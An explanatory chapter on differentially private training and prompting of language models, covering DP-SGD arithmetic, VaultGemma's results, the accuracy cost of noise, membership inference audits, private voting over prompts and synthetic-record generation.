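The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 1.0). If the noise is (0.7, −1.2), the noisy sum is (1.6, −0.2), and dividing by four gives (0.4, −0.05). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.04 and the second rises by 0.005. Clipping reduces the change in the sum from leaving out note 2 from a length of 5 to a length of 1. The noise hides a change of that size, just as it hid one patient in the hospital's diabetes count.

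In this tiny batch, the noise also reversed the direction of the second adjustment. A larger batch has more gradients to add up but gets the same amount of noise, so private training needs very large batches.

Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Picking every batch at random reduces the amount used, as sampling did for URANIA, and software adds up the total ε. That total applies even if an attacker sees the model after every step.

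Whoever runs these steps has the exact notes. If an AI company trains the model, the guarantee protects patients from the company's customers but not from the company. A hospital could instead train an open-weight model on its own machines and give the company only the finished model. The guarantee would then protect patients from the company too.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives ε as at most 2 and δ as about one in nine billion. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

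Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences. The collection had 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one step. The batches had to be this large because every parameter gets its own noise. With σ at 0.61, the noise across a billion parameters has a total length of about 19,000 times the clipping limit. Averaged over 518,000 sequences, that falls to about 0.04 times the limit, but with a batch of 1,000 it would have been 19 times the limit, much larger than the averaged gradient.

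To test for memorisation, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no matches, even when it allowed 10% of the tokens to differ. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some passages.

The loss of quality was large:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B, no noise | GPT-2, 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
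| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the model about five years behind models trained without differential privacy. That estimate is slightly too favorable to VaultGemma on HellaSwag.

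No larger model trained this way from scratch seems to have appeared since. Sinha's June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma as its example of private training at production scale. The largest open-weight models have nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as VaultGemma.

### Noise makes models invent facts

Most organisations would *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on their own records. This needs far less computing than training from scratch, but the guarantee covers only those records, not whatever the model memorised earlier.

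Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether a model fine-tuned with differential privacy learns facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data ended in 2020, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used software to check each statement against the original.

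| Model | Correct statements, AI topics | Correct statements, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing about these topics, but the model still wrote full articles and filled the gaps with false statements. The researchers suggest that noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Human checkers also found more unsupported statements in the private model's articles, though they often disagreed with the software about individual statements.

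VaultGemma had the same weakness. On the science topics, 39.5% of its statements were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles, yet it scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), which was built before they existed.

In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. At ε = 13 it learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 900 times during training. The number of repetitions needed is probably much lower with batches as large as VaultGemma's, since VaultGemma answers some general-knowledge questions.

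These failures follow from the definition. If a patient's diagnosis and the correct dose of a drug each appear in only one record, differential privacy has to hide both. A hospital could still use private fine-tuning to teach a model the layout of its letters or how to sort them by department, because thousands of records show the same pattern. The hospital should keep drug doses in a database that the model can query.

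### Can an attacker tell who was in the training data?

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than expected. Researchers often score these attacks by the chance that they rank a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

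Ordinary models trained from scratch on huge collections resist these attacks fairly well. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to build one of the strongest attacks known. It scored below 0.7 against models of up to 1 billion parameters that were trained on each text once. Training a small model on half as much text, with two passes instead of one, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

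Fine-tuning is riskier because the collection is smaller and the model may see each record several times. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked fine-tuned versions of Pythia, an open model with 1 billion parameters:

| Attack and type of text | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack, text like the original training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
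| Stronger attack, unfamiliar text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker attack, text like the original training data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker attack, unfamiliar text | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Noise clearly helps, but the last column has a problem. Apart from a tiny allowance for δ, differential privacy limits the score to

e<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

At ε = 0.1 the formula allows a score of at most 0.525, so scores of 0.61 and 0.64 should be impossible. Either the training was less private than the researchers calculated, or the attack detected something other than membership, such as a difference between the texts they trained on and the texts they held back. The stronger attack's scores at ε = 8 may be too high for the same reason, but the formula can't be used to check this because it allows scores up to 0.9997 there.

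An average score can also hide a danger to a few people. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that checks whether a model gives the right word an unusually high probability even when it predicts the wrong one. With one false alarm allowed per thousand texts, the attack detected 14.0% of the training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

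Auditors measure the worst case by planting invented records, called *canaries*, and looking for traces of them in the model. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write odd but plausible emails as canaries. They tested these on a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with so little noise that its formal guarantee was worthless (μ was at least several hundred, compared with about 2.3 in the earlier census example). Some of the new canaries left a detectable trace, while older kinds left almost none. Even a little noise therefore protects ordinary records quite well, but an audit with the older canaries would have wrongly passed the model as safe.

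### A secret that appears in many records

Critics point out that VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, whereas private facts often appear in several. Google's training collection included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit. For a text that appears seven times, the total ε is up to 14, which could raise a 1% suspicion to 99.99%. Google's memorisation test sampled passages at random, so most had probably appeared only once or twice.

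In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, VaultGemma, which was trained with noise, completed the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained without noise, did so in 10.9%, so noise reduced the copying by about 30%.

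They couldn't confirm that Google had trained on these passages, and text that appears so often is frequently boilerplate, such as software licences. In a second test, they gave the model 200 prompts such as "You can call Mark at" and twice got a real person's details, which they confirmed online. This is worrying but doesn't prove the model had memorised a record, because the prompts used very common first names.

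Google's Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that a model will generally be able to provide a fact that many sequences contain. They write that a user's whole data is a better privacy unit when the trainer knows which records belong to which user. The trainer can protect data at the user level by keeping only a few records per user, or by averaging all of a user's gradients and clipping the average.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the second method worsened a small GPT-2 model's predictions. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

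| Data and privacy unit | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, one sender | 18.6 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| Book summaries, one book | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.4 |

The loss on the emails is severe. The table compares private training with non-private training, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the larger unit. One email would be a poor unit because the median sender had two emails in the data and one sender had 5,049.

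A larger unit also has to group together the records about the person it is meant to protect. Treating each sender as a unit protects the people who wrote the emails, but not a colleague whose illness ten of them discussed. A hospital would need to group letters by patient instead of by doctor, and even then a letter about a mother might mention her daughter's diagnosis. Removing duplicate documents helps with exact copies, but not with the same secret told in different words.

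### A vote among 100 prompts

An organisation can also leave the model unchanged and put examples in the prompt. *How to prompt LLMs with private data?* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues) found that a model is noticeably more confident about a text already in its prompt, so an outsider can often tell which examples the organisation used.

One way to protect the examples is to divide them among many prompts and count the model's answers as votes. Suppose an insurer has 500 past claims and wants to know whether to pay a new one. It splits the past claims among 100 prompts, five to each, and adds the new claim to every prompt. The model answers "pay" to 71 prompts and "refuse" to 29.

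Each old claim is in only one prompt, so removing it can switch at most one vote. A switched vote would make the counts 70 and 30 or 72 and 28. Both counts change by 1, so at ε = 1 the insurer adds Laplace noise with scale 2 to each. The noisy counts might be 68.7 and 31.9, and the insurer releases only the winner, "pay". With a lead this large, the noise almost never changes the winner.

With a vote of 51 to 49, however, the noise makes "refuse" win 28% of the time. If removing one old claim made the vote 50 to 50, "refuse" would win half the time. That is 1.8 times as often, which is within the limit of 2.72. The noise makes the answer unreliable exactly when one person's claim could have decided it.

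This protects the 500 old claimants from anyone who reads the answer, but not from the company that runs the model, which receives all 500 claims. Duan and colleagues tested their method on GPT-3 and Claude and left protection against a malicious provider to future work. The more recent *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) assumes that the model retains nothing from earlier interactions, but a provider may still keep logs.

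The vote may also expose the new claimant. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who can repeat a question can work out the vote counts from how often each answer wins. In the paper's tests, the counts revealed traits such as the race, gender or age of the person the question was about. The guarantee covers only the examples, so this attack doesn't break it. The attack would be impossible without the noise. Storing the first answer and returning it every time would stop exact repeats, but not reworded ones.

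Voting also takes 100 requests to the model for each new claim and adds 1 to ε each time, so the insurer would exceed any sensible limit on ε within days. It can instead use the private records once to create a few artificial examples, then reuse them without adding to ε. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) did this with four examples at ε = 1. With them, GPT-3 Babbage, a small early model, got 50.7% of answers right on one benchmark, compared with 35.4% without examples and 50.6% with real ones. On some tasks, examples that the model made up without seeing any private data also worked, so an organisation should try those first.

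If a small local model reads the records, the provider doesn't need to receive them. *DP-OPT* (2023) uses a noisy vote over hundreds of prompts to write a set of instructions. According to *Data-adaptive Differentially Private Prompt Synthesis for In-Context Learning* (2024), DP-OPT does this on the user's side and sends only the finished instructions to the cloud model.

### Synthetic records chosen by a local vote

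*Private Evolution* produces artificial records without letting any outside model read the real ones. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, noting that commercial fine-tuning services did not offer differential privacy and that uploading sensitive data to them could itself violate privacy. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted it to text. A hospital with 2,000 discharge letters could use it like this:

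1. **Propose.** The hospital asks an outside model to write 100 discharge letters, without telling it anything about its patients.
2. **Vote.** On the hospital's own computers, software turns all the letters into embeddings. Each real letter votes for the artificial letter closest to it.
3. **Add noise.** The hospital adds noise to the vote counts and draws letters in proportion to the result.
4. **Vary.** The outside model rewrites the chosen letters, and the process starts again.

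Part of one round at ε = 1 might look like this:

| Artificial letter | Votes | Votes with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement, home after four days | 61 | 60.2 |
| Chest pain, no cause found | 34 | 36.1 |
| Rare enzyme disorder | 1 | −0.9 |
| Snake bite | 0 | 1.4 |

One patient's letter changes one count by 1, so the noise needs a scale of only 1. The provider sees which artificial letters the hospital wants rewritten, but that choice depends on the records only through the noisy counts. The hospital must calculate the embeddings itself, because sending patients' letters to an outside embedding service would reveal the information the method is meant to protect.

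Letters about hip replacements and chest pain will dominate the next round, while those about the enzyme disorder will probably disappear. Ten rounds at ε = 1 would also add up to ε = 10. To keep the total at 1, the hospital would have to use ε = 0.1 per round, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to 14 and make 34 votes hard to distinguish from none. The method therefore suits organisations with many records and common cases.

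It also needs an outside model that can write text close to the real records. The original version produced poor text, so the 2024 paper added ways to make the samples better and more varied. The paper reports results competitive with private fine-tuning. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes two ways to vary a sample: asking the model to rephrase it, or blanking out random words and having the model fill them in.

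In April 2025 Apple described a related method for improving features such as email summaries. It said it would write a large set of invented messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, and send their embeddings to devices whose owners had agreed to share analytics. Each device compares these with a few recent emails and picks the closest invented message. Differential privacy lets Apple learn which messages devices pick most often, without learning what any particular device picked. Apple can then use the popular messages to create training or test data, while the real emails stay on the device.

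An organisation that fully trusts its own computers can also put real records directly into a model's prompt and add the protection as the model chooses each word. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes this method. Words that the model could have predicted without the records add no privacy loss, which helps most with forms and other structured text. If the model runs on a provider's server, the provider again receives the records.

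Artificial text can leak the private records used to train the model that wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on Enron emails without noise, after planting 3,000 test emails, called canaries, ten times each. They used it to generate 100,000 new emails, then trained a second model on those alone. The second model assigned higher probabilities to the planted emails than to similar ones the first model had never seen, and could complete some of their endings. Releasing only the artificial emails did help, because this attack was much weaker than one on the fine-tuned model itself. But a hospital that skipped the noise would have no limit on what a better attack might recover.
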